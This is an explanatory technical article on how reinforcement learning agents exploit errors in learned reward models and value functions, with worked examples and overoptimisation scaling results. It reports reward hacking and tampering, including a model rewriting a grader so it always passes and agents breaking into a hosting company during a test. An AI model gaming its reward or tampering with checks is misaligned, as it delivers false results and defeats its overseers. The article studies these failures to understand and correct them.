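# How reinforcement learning agents exploit learned reward and value functions, and how contrastive penalties correct them

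## Learned rewards, value functions and the data behind them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Most other tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or answering a medical question, have no known formula for good work, so developers train a second model on examples or human judgements to supply the reward. That model has errors, and an agent trained on its output for long enough tends to reach states that the model mistakenly rates highly, usually states unlike any in the model's training data. Researchers consider this a form of reward hacking. One family of remedies adds a term to the reward model's training that lowers its scores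 for states the agent favours and raises them for data the developers trust.

### States, returns and values

Take a household robot that has to move a mug from the table to the dish rack. The state is the present situation, so far as it bears on what happens next: where the arm, the mug and the rack are. (The robot has only camera images and joint readings to go by, and a camera can miss things.) An action is one motor command. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the mug stands in the rack and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

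$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mug that reaches the rack on the third step gives a return of 0.81, and one that takes a detour and arrives on the sixth gives 0.59. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of the discount in a corridor of five cells with the reward at one end. At $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the goal has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, a detour is worth as much as the direct route, so the values don't indicate which way to move. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest path has the highest return.

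A value function predicts the return. It comes in two versions, one for a state and one for a state together with the next action:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows $\pi$. For example, when the robot holds the mug just above the rack, lowering it and letting go completes the task at once, so that action has $Q = 1$. Letting go from too high breaks the mug, so that action has $Q = 0$. If the policy chooses the first action 80 percent of the time and the second otherwise, the state has a value $V$ of 0.8.

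The reward in that state is still zero, since the mug is not yet in the rack. A reward concerns only the present step, while a value concerns the whole future under a particular policy. If the robot becomes clumsier, the value of holding the mug above the rack falls, although the reward function stays the same. Many algorithms choose the action with the highest $Q$, so an error in $Q$ can directly cause a wrong movement.

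### Four ways to learn a score

In a simulator, a few lines of code can read a mug's position and compute the reward. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that in real scenes, the variables that matter are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose a general solution in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which a reward model learns from the user's feedback and the agent trains on the reward model's output. The proposal assumes that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it, which is true of many tasks but not all.

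The simplest way to train a reward model is regression, which fits a function to recorded states, actions and measured rewards, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and measured rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start from a seed dataset that deliberately contains no exploits. For their gridworlds, which are small simulated floor plans, they collected the data in a version without the loophole. For simulated robot bodies, recordings of random movement were enough, because random movement rarely triggers the loophole. Such data cover only the states that the recording policy reached. A household robot that moves its joints at random will seldom lift a mug, let alone bring it to the rack, so a reward model fitted to those recordings has to extrapolate in the states that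 matter for the task.

Often there are no measured rewards to regress on. People find it hard to put a number on an answer or a film clip, and easier to say which of two is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a score $r$. It sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that people's choices become as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P(A \succ B)$ over all pairs in which people chose $A$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard recipe for language models. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.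 It also assumes that a single consistent score underlies the choices, which Zhang and colleagues note may not be true. The data cover only the answers or clips that labellers were shown, typically the output of an earlier version of the same agent, but the reward model also scores answers in styles that no labeller saw.

A success classifier is a model that outputs the probability that a state counts as a finished task. Developers train it on examples of success and examples of failure, and the robot receives the probability, or its logarithm, as reward. The successes are easy to come by. The failures are whatever the developers thought to include: the mug on the table, the mug on the floor, perhaps not a hand held in front of the camera. (Some methods keep adding the agent's own states as failures during training.)

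Progress models give the robot feedback before the task is done. They are usually trained on videos of successful demonstrations, with each frame labelled by its position in the clip, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. This labelling takes little human work, but it equates progress with elapsed time. A robot that picks up a mug, drops it and picks it up again loses progress when it drops the mug, and a dataset of smooth successes contains no such reversals. Zhang and colleagues list failures, reversals, plateaus and recoveries as the behaviour on which these models most need testing, and they observe that a benchmark of only successful clips cannot distinguish a model that tracks progress from one that tracks elapsed time. Developers try to supply the missing failures by cutting clips short, running them backwards or pairing them with the wrong instruction. The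 survey warns that these synthetic failures must remain physically plausible, or they introduce new flaws for an agent to exploit.

Some robotics researchers skip reward training altogether. They show the camera image to a large off-the-shelf vision-language model, ask whether the task is complete, and use the probability of the word "true" as the reward. The data behind this reward are the general images and text used to train the model, and it is unclear how well they cover one robot's view of one kitchen. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

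A value function is also a learned score. It is trained on recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of transitions and cannot collect more. This dataset may include many transitions from a state but none for some of the actions available there.

### The states a policy visits

Every one of these datasets has some distribution of states, which can be written $\mu(s)$. The policy has a distribution of its own. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions $\tau$ is

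$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution and the last factor describes how the world responds to an action. Adding up over sequences gives the share of (discounted) time that the agent spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

$d_\pi$ depends on the policy at every step, so a small change in what the robot does near the table can shift where it is ten steps later and change much of $d_\pi$. The dataset distribution $\mu$ does not depend on $\pi$, so it stays fixed when a policy update changes $d_\pi$.

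A state is out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent under $\mu$. Hardly any camera image occurs twice, so in practice a state counts as out-of-distribution when the data contain nothing similar to it in the respects that affect the model's output. There is no agreed threshold for similarity.

Suppose an early policy of the mug robot recorded the 10,000 frames used to train the reward model, and the gripper hides the rack from the camera in 5 of them. Suppose the model scores those frames at 0.9 when the right score is 0. This mistake adds only 0.00045 to the average score over the original data, and nobody would notice it in a test on held-out frames. Training the policy then makes the movements that earn 0.9 more frequent. Once the gripper hides the rack 40 percent of the time, the same mistake adds 0.36. The reward model has not changed, and its dataset will still hold only five such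 frames unless developers carry out a separate round of labelling.

Leike and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good behaviour it has not yet tried and to keep it from exploring bad behaviour. They consider distribution shift a worse problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a broken policy if the reward model is intact. They knew of no principled solution.

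### Reward hacking and its causes

"Reward hacking" has many definitions. The one that Opryshko and colleagues use is convenient because it applies to a single policy update. Let $R$ be the reward on which the agent trains (the proxy), let $R^*$ be a reward that expresses the true objective, meaning what the designer wants, and let $J$ be the expected return. An update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is reward hacking if

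$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

So the proxy return rises while the true return falls. One of their test worlds shows why the definition needs both conditions. The agent is supposed to move a box up by stepping on arrows, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5 points. In the main version, the agent scores highest by using the down-arrows to press that cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. In another version, it can collect the 5 points and still move the box up. The points are still undeserved, but collecting them doesn't harm the task, so it doesn't count as hacking.

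How common are proxies that permit such an update? The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* has a discouraging answer. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other, and it shows that over the set of all stochastic policies this practically never holds unless one of the rewards is constant. (Rewards that rank all policies alike are a trivial exception.) The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum,

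$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\, r(s,a)$$

and is therefore linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Two linear functions that slope in different directions always leave some direction in which one goes up and the other down. This is a result about what exists. Whether training will actually take the harmful direction, and how soon, depends on the algorithm and on the shape of the errors.

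Different faults can lead to such an update. The best-known example involves no learned score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The developers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. More data would not have helped, because the game counted points correctly and the fault lay in the choice of reward. The remedy is to choose a different reward.

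In tampering, the agent interferes with whatever produces the reward. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, gives the example of a model that overwrites a grading function so that it always returns a pass. Leike and colleagues list other targets, including the user's feedback, the observation that the reward model receives and the memory cell that stores the reward. They suggest that improving the software and hardware around the reward model is a better defence than making the model more accurate. The best-known incidents of 2026, such as the July break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity test, were mostly tampering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, likewise separates the exploitation of learned rewards from the exploitation of test suites and the manipulation of the test environment.

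The remaining errors are in the learned score itself, when the designer's aim is sound and the machinery is untouched. They can come from wrong labels or from poor generalisation. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from human feedback. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which the human evaluator mistook for a grasp. Because the labels were wrong, more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. In other cases the labels are right, but the model extrapolates badly beyond them. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

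## Why optimisation finds the errors of a learned score

Training moves an agent towards the states that score highest. Some score highest because they are good and others because the model overrates them, and the score alone does not show which are which.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose $n$ states are equally good, and the model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of a state chosen in advance is right on average. But the agent picks the state with the highest score, and since all the states are worth the same, that is the one with the largest error. Its score is too high by $\sigma\kappa_n$ on average, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That is about 1.5 standard deviations among 10 states, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Smith and Winkler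 (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate.

Real options differ in worth, which softens the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the scores and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences. Then

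$$\text{average overrating of the top state} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma_s\,\kappa_n$$

If true worth and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then $h^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_s = 1.41$. The best-scored of 100 states scores about 3.5 above average, and half of that excess is true worth. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their own simulation shows the same pattern, with the expected disappointment shrinking as the options' true values move apart.

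Accepting only apparent improvements adds a bias of its own. If a change lowers performance by $e$ and is measured with a normal error of mean zero and standard deviation $e$, the measurements that show an improvement are too high by about $1.53e$ on average.

In all these examples the designer gets less than the score promised, but more search never makes the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make this exact. If the score is the true worth $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normal, then a state with score $x$ has an expected true worth of

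$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

which rises with $x$ for as long as the search goes on. Independent normal noise therefore explains why a learned score promises too much, and cannot explain why the true objective falls.

A few large errors can lead optimisation to choose states that are no better than average. We can see this by adding one kind of exploit to the example in which worth and error both have a standard deviation of 1. One state in a thousand shows a broken mug and gets a score of 20, although it is worth no more than the average state (zero).

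| States searched | Chance that a broken mug wins | Expected true worth of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A little search against a learned score improves results, because options that the score wrongly rates highly are too rare to turn up. As the search grows, it finds one almost every time, and the earlier gains disappear.

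### Errors that many states share

A real model's errors are correlated. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so if it overrates one frame in which the gripper hides the rack, it probably overrates the next frame too.

Errors shared between states make the selection effect smaller within a single choice. An error common to all states does not change their ranking, so it cancels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which every score is too high by the same constant and the output that scores best is still the best. If 90 percent of the error variance is common to all states, the overrating of the top-scoring state among 100 equally good ones drops from 2.5 standard deviations to 0.8. If 1,000 frames fall into ten kinds and all frames of a kind share the same error, the agent chooses among only ten errors, and the overrating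 is 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3.2.

Over a whole episode, however, clustered errors distort the total reward more than independent ones. Suppose the robot acts for 100 steps and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each frame. Independent errors mostly offset each other, so the total is off by about 1. If the robot instead holds its gripper where every frame is overrated by 0.1, the total is off by 10. Clustered errors are also easier for the robot to learn to exploit. It will rarely reach a single overrated frame among correctly scored ones, and the nearby frames earn no extra reward that would lead it there. When a whole region is overrated, many small changes of movement lead into it, and each of them earns more reward.

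The size of the error therefore matters less than whether it correlates with something the agent can do more of. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an example from automated prompt editing. One edit raised a system's score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent on a measure of how well its reasons matched the expected ones. The edit had made the system copy the expected wording, and the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

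### Low average error, large loss

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data, but they want it to produce a policy with low regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true return and the return the policy actually gets. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) shows that, for a fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model reaches that level and still produces a policy with high regret.

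A small example shows both halves of the result. The mug can end up in the rack (true reward 1), on the table (0) or in the bin (0). In the dataset, 50 percent of the examples show the rack, 49 percent the table and 1 percent the bin. The reward model scores the rack and the table correctly but gives the bin a score of 2. Its average error is 0.02, which would look excellent in a test report. The policy that maximises the score puts every mug in the bin, so its regret is 1, the worst possible. Halving the share of bin examples lowers the average error to 0.01 but leaves the regret at 1.

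With the dataset fixed, the bin can outrank the rack only if the model's errors on the two add up to at least 1. Each makes up at least 1 percent of the data, so any model with an average error below 0.01 ranks the rack first. This threshold depends on the data share of the rarest outcome that matters. For camera images or written answers, that share is practically zero, and no real model has an average error that low.

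Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

A crude proxy that leaves out part of the task can still be hackable, even if it never rewards anything harmful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) proves that, under certain conditions, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are the trivial ones already mentioned, in which one reward is constant or both rank the policies identically. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of available policies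 must also contain an "open set", which roughly means some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities.

The proof is easiest to follow if an agent may choose between policies at random at the start and then keep to its choice. Suppose the two rewards agree on a best policy and a worst one. Mixing these two in varying proportions gives every value from the worst to the best, so under each reward any other policy scores the same as some mixture. Suppose a policy scores the same as the mixture with 30 percent of the best policy under the first reward, and the same as the one with 70 percent under the second. The half-and-half mixture then scores higher than that policy under the first reward and lower under the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means that both rewards rank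 the policies in the same order.

Restricting the agent to policies that do well by the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still contain slight variations. With a finite list of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms, because no set scores higher than another by the proxy but lower in truth. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic, cleans the bedroom one day in ten and never cleans the kitchen averages 1.1 points both by the proxy and in truth. One that always cleans just the attic and the kitchen gets 1 by the proxy and 2 in truth, so training on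 the proxy favours the worse robot.

The definition counts any reversal, however slight or unlikely to come up in training. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds it too restrictive and builds a definition on correlation instead. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, so any assurance has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation, or from knowledge of the particular errors.

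### Unfamiliar states and shortcuts in the data

The exploits described so far occur where training data are sparse. A model can also learn a wrong rule where data are plentiful, if the wrong rule and the right one give the same answers there. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found this in a grid of 11 by 11 cells with a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and covers it. They trained a reward model by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert policy, so noisy or biased human labels could not have caused the error.

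The model matched the true reward closely on these transitions. But saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect an output, suggested that its output depended little on the earlier of its two input frames, which shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a simpler rule, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the new frame and 1 otherwise. The agent hides the goal when it stands on it. They tested the guess with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the model output nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When there were two goals and the agent had just reached one, the model output nearly 0. When there were many goals on the grid, the output was strongly negative.

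A reward model that has learned the wrong rule can still produce a good policy. In a new grid with two goals, the model's outputs were far off, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The model still gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal still ranked highest. Michaud and colleagues point out that this would fail if the grid also had an object that removed all the goals when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of zero.

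They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout it relied on the ball, because the display there changes one step too late to be useful. Agents trained on the Seaquest model averaged 712 points with the display on screen and 540 without it, compared with 1,746 and 934 for agents trained on the true reward. The shortcut did some harm, but the agents still learned something from the noisier reward.

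The two kinds of error need different data to correct them. If the model errs because it has seen too few frames of a hidden rack, more such frames will help, and so may a training term that lowers scores where data are sparse. In the grid world, more expert runs would not correct the shortcut, because both rules fit them perfectly. Grids without a goal, labelled 0, would distinguish the two rules. Lowering scores for unfamiliar states helps against a shortcut only if the exploit looks unfamiliar, as a grid without a goal does. If a model rates padded answers highly because long answers in its data tended to be better, a few extra sentences may not make an answer look unfamiliar.

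### Frozen reward models and overoptimisation curves

The Atari experiment with a frozen reward model comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The agents learned nine games without seeing the score, using recorded expert play and comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program with access to the game's true rewards made up to 6,800 comparisons, so human mistakes did not affect them. In most games, the resulting reward model agreed reasonably well with the true reward.

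For the runs with a frozen reward model, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves for these three games show only one run each, but in all three the predicted reward rises while the game score falls sharply. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When labelling continued during training, an annotator could mark an exploit as bad once it became common in the agent's play.

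Gao and colleagues plotted this kind of effect as a curve. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labelled pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

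Their measure of optimisation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score first rises by roughly $\alpha$ per unit of $d$, and then the term with $\beta$ takes over. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted, not from a theory, but the first one passed a proper test. They had settled on it with data up to $n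 = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely did better than chance. Of the two policy sizes tried, the larger gained less from optimisation but overoptimised no faster. Gao and colleagues argue that the gold score rose more slowly than the proxy score because of independent noise, and eventually fell mainly because of answers outside the proxy's training data. This explanation fits the arithmetic of selection, but they did not test the two causes separately.

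*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning describes it there too. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic.

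Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers. With $M$ comparisons, this peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, the formula explains 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57 percent for growth in proportion to $M$. But $\log M$ without the square root explains 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

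Their explanation brings back the selection effect, this time as a limit on real gains. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Then the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. In the model behind the formula, the data carry no information about any other answer, so a policy that picks one of those gets an average result. At most, the policy can pick the best of roughly $2pM$ known answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, the data contain no more information to guide optimisation, and continuing risks overoptimisation. The derivation is a simplification, because real reward models generalise to answers they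 have not seen. Aouad and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning and used no human labels, so the update is narrower than the original.

### Agents that plan ahead

In all these experiments, a policy or a sampler had to produce an exploit before optimisation could favour it. An agent that plans can score imagined futures before it acts, using a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this ability matters.

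The pessimistic argument applies even if human labels are perfect but too expensive to collect at every step, and developers keep labelling the agent's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model on it. The model will still be wrong about some states that nobody has visited. A planner that compares futures by predicted score will favour any of these states that the model scores too highly, as a trained policy does, but without having visited them. Developers can then label the exploit only after it first occurs, which is too late if it does lasting harm.

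Others reply that the planner is only one part of the agent, and that the whole agent decides which plans to consider. People mostly adapt plans that have worked before. Someone who knows that flattery clouds their judgement can avoid flatterers, and doesn't go looking for the most effective one. Likewise, an agent with roughly sound values and some knowledge of its own weaknesses would have no reason to search for inputs that fool its value function. If so, a learned score doesn't have to be robust to every possible input.

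The grid world with the goal-removing object tests the pessimistic argument. An agent that learns by trial and error has to bump into the object first, and an annotator could then label the empty grid 0. A planner that knows what the object does will compute that touching it earns 1, and if the object is nearer than the goal, the planner will go to the object on its first attempt. This only works if the world model is right about a state the agent has never been in. If the mug robot has never covered its own camera, it may predict the resulting image badly, and a plan based on a bad prediction can fail to produce the expected score. Prediction errors can therefore prevent the agent from exploiting the learned score, but better world models remove this accidental protection.

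Best-of-$n$ sampling tests whether limiting a planner to familiar plans prevents exploitation. It is the simplest form of planning, scoring every candidate before delivering one, and its candidates are familiar because they all come from the unchanged language model. Gao and colleagues still found that the gold score peaked and then fell as $n$ grew. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that at least one candidate is an exploit. If one familiar plan in 10,000 is an exploit with a very high score, a planner that considers 10 plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. The chance rises to about 10 percent with 1,000 plans and is close to 100 percent with 100,000. Limiting the planner to familiar plans therefore delays the problem, and the delay is longer when exploits are rarer.

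The reply now depends on the agent knowing its own weaknesses. No experiment described here tests that, and Gao and colleagues expected no deliberate manipulation in their results because their models were too weak for it. Agents in 2026 are no longer too weak. Those that broke into Hugging Face planned long attacks, although they attacked the systems around a test and not a learned score. The caution the reply assumes also has to survive training. If training uses the same learned score to choose which behaviour to reinforce, a plan that exploits the score will score higher than a cautious one, and further training will weaken the caution. The reply is most convincing for agents that consider few plans, stay close to familiar ones and receive no further training on the score, but such agents will also miss many good plans that nobody has tried.

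## How errors enter and spread in a value function

Unlike a reward model, which learns from supplied labels, a value function learns mostly from its own predictions, so one wrong prediction can become the training target for many others.

### The Bellman update

The slow way to learn what an action is worth is to play on to the end of the episode and add up the rewards. Most algorithms take a shortcut called bootstrapping. They look one step ahead and let the value function's own estimate stand in for the rest:

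$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ runs over the actions available there. The right-hand side is the target, and training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. This is the Q-learning form of the Bellman update. If the values are stored in a table and training keeps updating every action in every state, the table converges to the true values of the best policy.

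Overestimation comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose the next state offers three actions, each worth 0.5, and the current estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The estimates are right on average, but the update uses the 0.7. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the target is 0.63 when it should be 0.45. This is the selection effect again, now built into the training rule and repeated at every update. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that maximisation turns errors into a lasting overestimate even if they are not initially biased upwards.

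Double DQN, a common variant, chooses the next action with the current network and scores it with an older copy. This reduces overestimation if the two copies err on different actions, but the target is still too high if both overrate the same one.

### One false value in a chain of four states

Say the robot's task has four states: the mug stands on the table (A), the gripper holds it (B), the arm has lifted it (C), and it hangs just above the rack (D). Moving on from A, B or C earns no reward. Lowering the mug at D earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 1 at D, 0.9 at C, 0.81 at B and 0.73 at A.

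At D the robot could also throw the mug at the rack, which would break the mug and end the episode with a reward of 0. The dataset contains no throws, so the network extrapolates from other actions and gives the throw a value of 5. The table shows the highest estimated action value in each state as the updates proceed.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
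| Before any update | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| After one round | 0.73 | 0.81 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| After two rounds | 0.73 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| After three rounds | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

The estimated value of A is five times too high, even though every reward and transition in the dataset is correct and A may be the state with the most data. Discounting shrinks the error by only 10 percent per step, from 4 at D to 2.9 at A.

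The error can also change what the robot does at A. Suppose it could hand the mug to a person there, which is worth 0.8. That is better than carrying the mug itself, which is worth 0.73. But the robot estimates that carrying the mug is worth 3.65, so it carries the mug to D and throws it.

In this example the false value stayed at 5. In a neural network it can grow, because raising one output also raises the outputs for similar inputs. Suppose the value of the throw is always 1.2 times the value at C. The target for C is then $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ times the current value at C, so each round raises that value by 8 percent. After 30 rounds it is about ten times as high, and it keeps growing.

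### Why new experience corrects the error

An agent that still interacts with the world will act on its mistake. It reaches D, throws the mug and receives 0. The throw ends the episode, so its target is 0 and includes no estimate of future rewards. If each update moves the value a tenth of the way to the target, 16 updates bring it from 5 to below 1. This can take fewer than 16 throws, since the algorithm can store the transition and train on it repeatedly. Lowering the mug then has the highest estimated value at D again, and the correction spreads back to A by the same route as the error.

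Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimates can be useful here, because they lead the agent to states it knows little about. Underestimates are harder to fix. If the network gives the correct action a value of −1, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will never try it, so some random exploration is necessary.

With a fixed dataset, the agent never tries the throw. No transition in the data has it as its action, so no target ever lowers its value, however long training runs, and the 5 still enters the target for C in every round. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a value table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a different world, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. In the mug example, throwing a mug in that world gives a reward of 5.

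### Training on another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues call the false values of unrecorded actions extrapolation error, and they list several sources. The dataset may have no data on an action, or too few samples to represent an action with random outcomes accurately. Training also weights each transition by how common it is in the dataset, so the fit can be poor for the states and actions the new policy visits.

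They tested how much damage this does on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which a policy network learns to output the action that the value network scores highest. One agent collected data in the usual way, and another had to learn from those data without ever acting, except when the researchers evaluated it. There were three setups, each with five random seeds:

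- In one, the learner received all the transitions from another agent's full training run of 1 million steps. That agent had added strong random noise (0.5) to its actions to make the data diverse.
- In another, the two agents trained side by side for 1 million steps on the same stored transitions. Only one of them chose the actions, with noise of 0.1.
- In the last, a fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded 1 million transitions.

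In all three setups, the passive learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The side-by-side result is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in their random starting weights and in which one acted. The gap appeared in every trial. Only the active agent's value estimates stayed stable.

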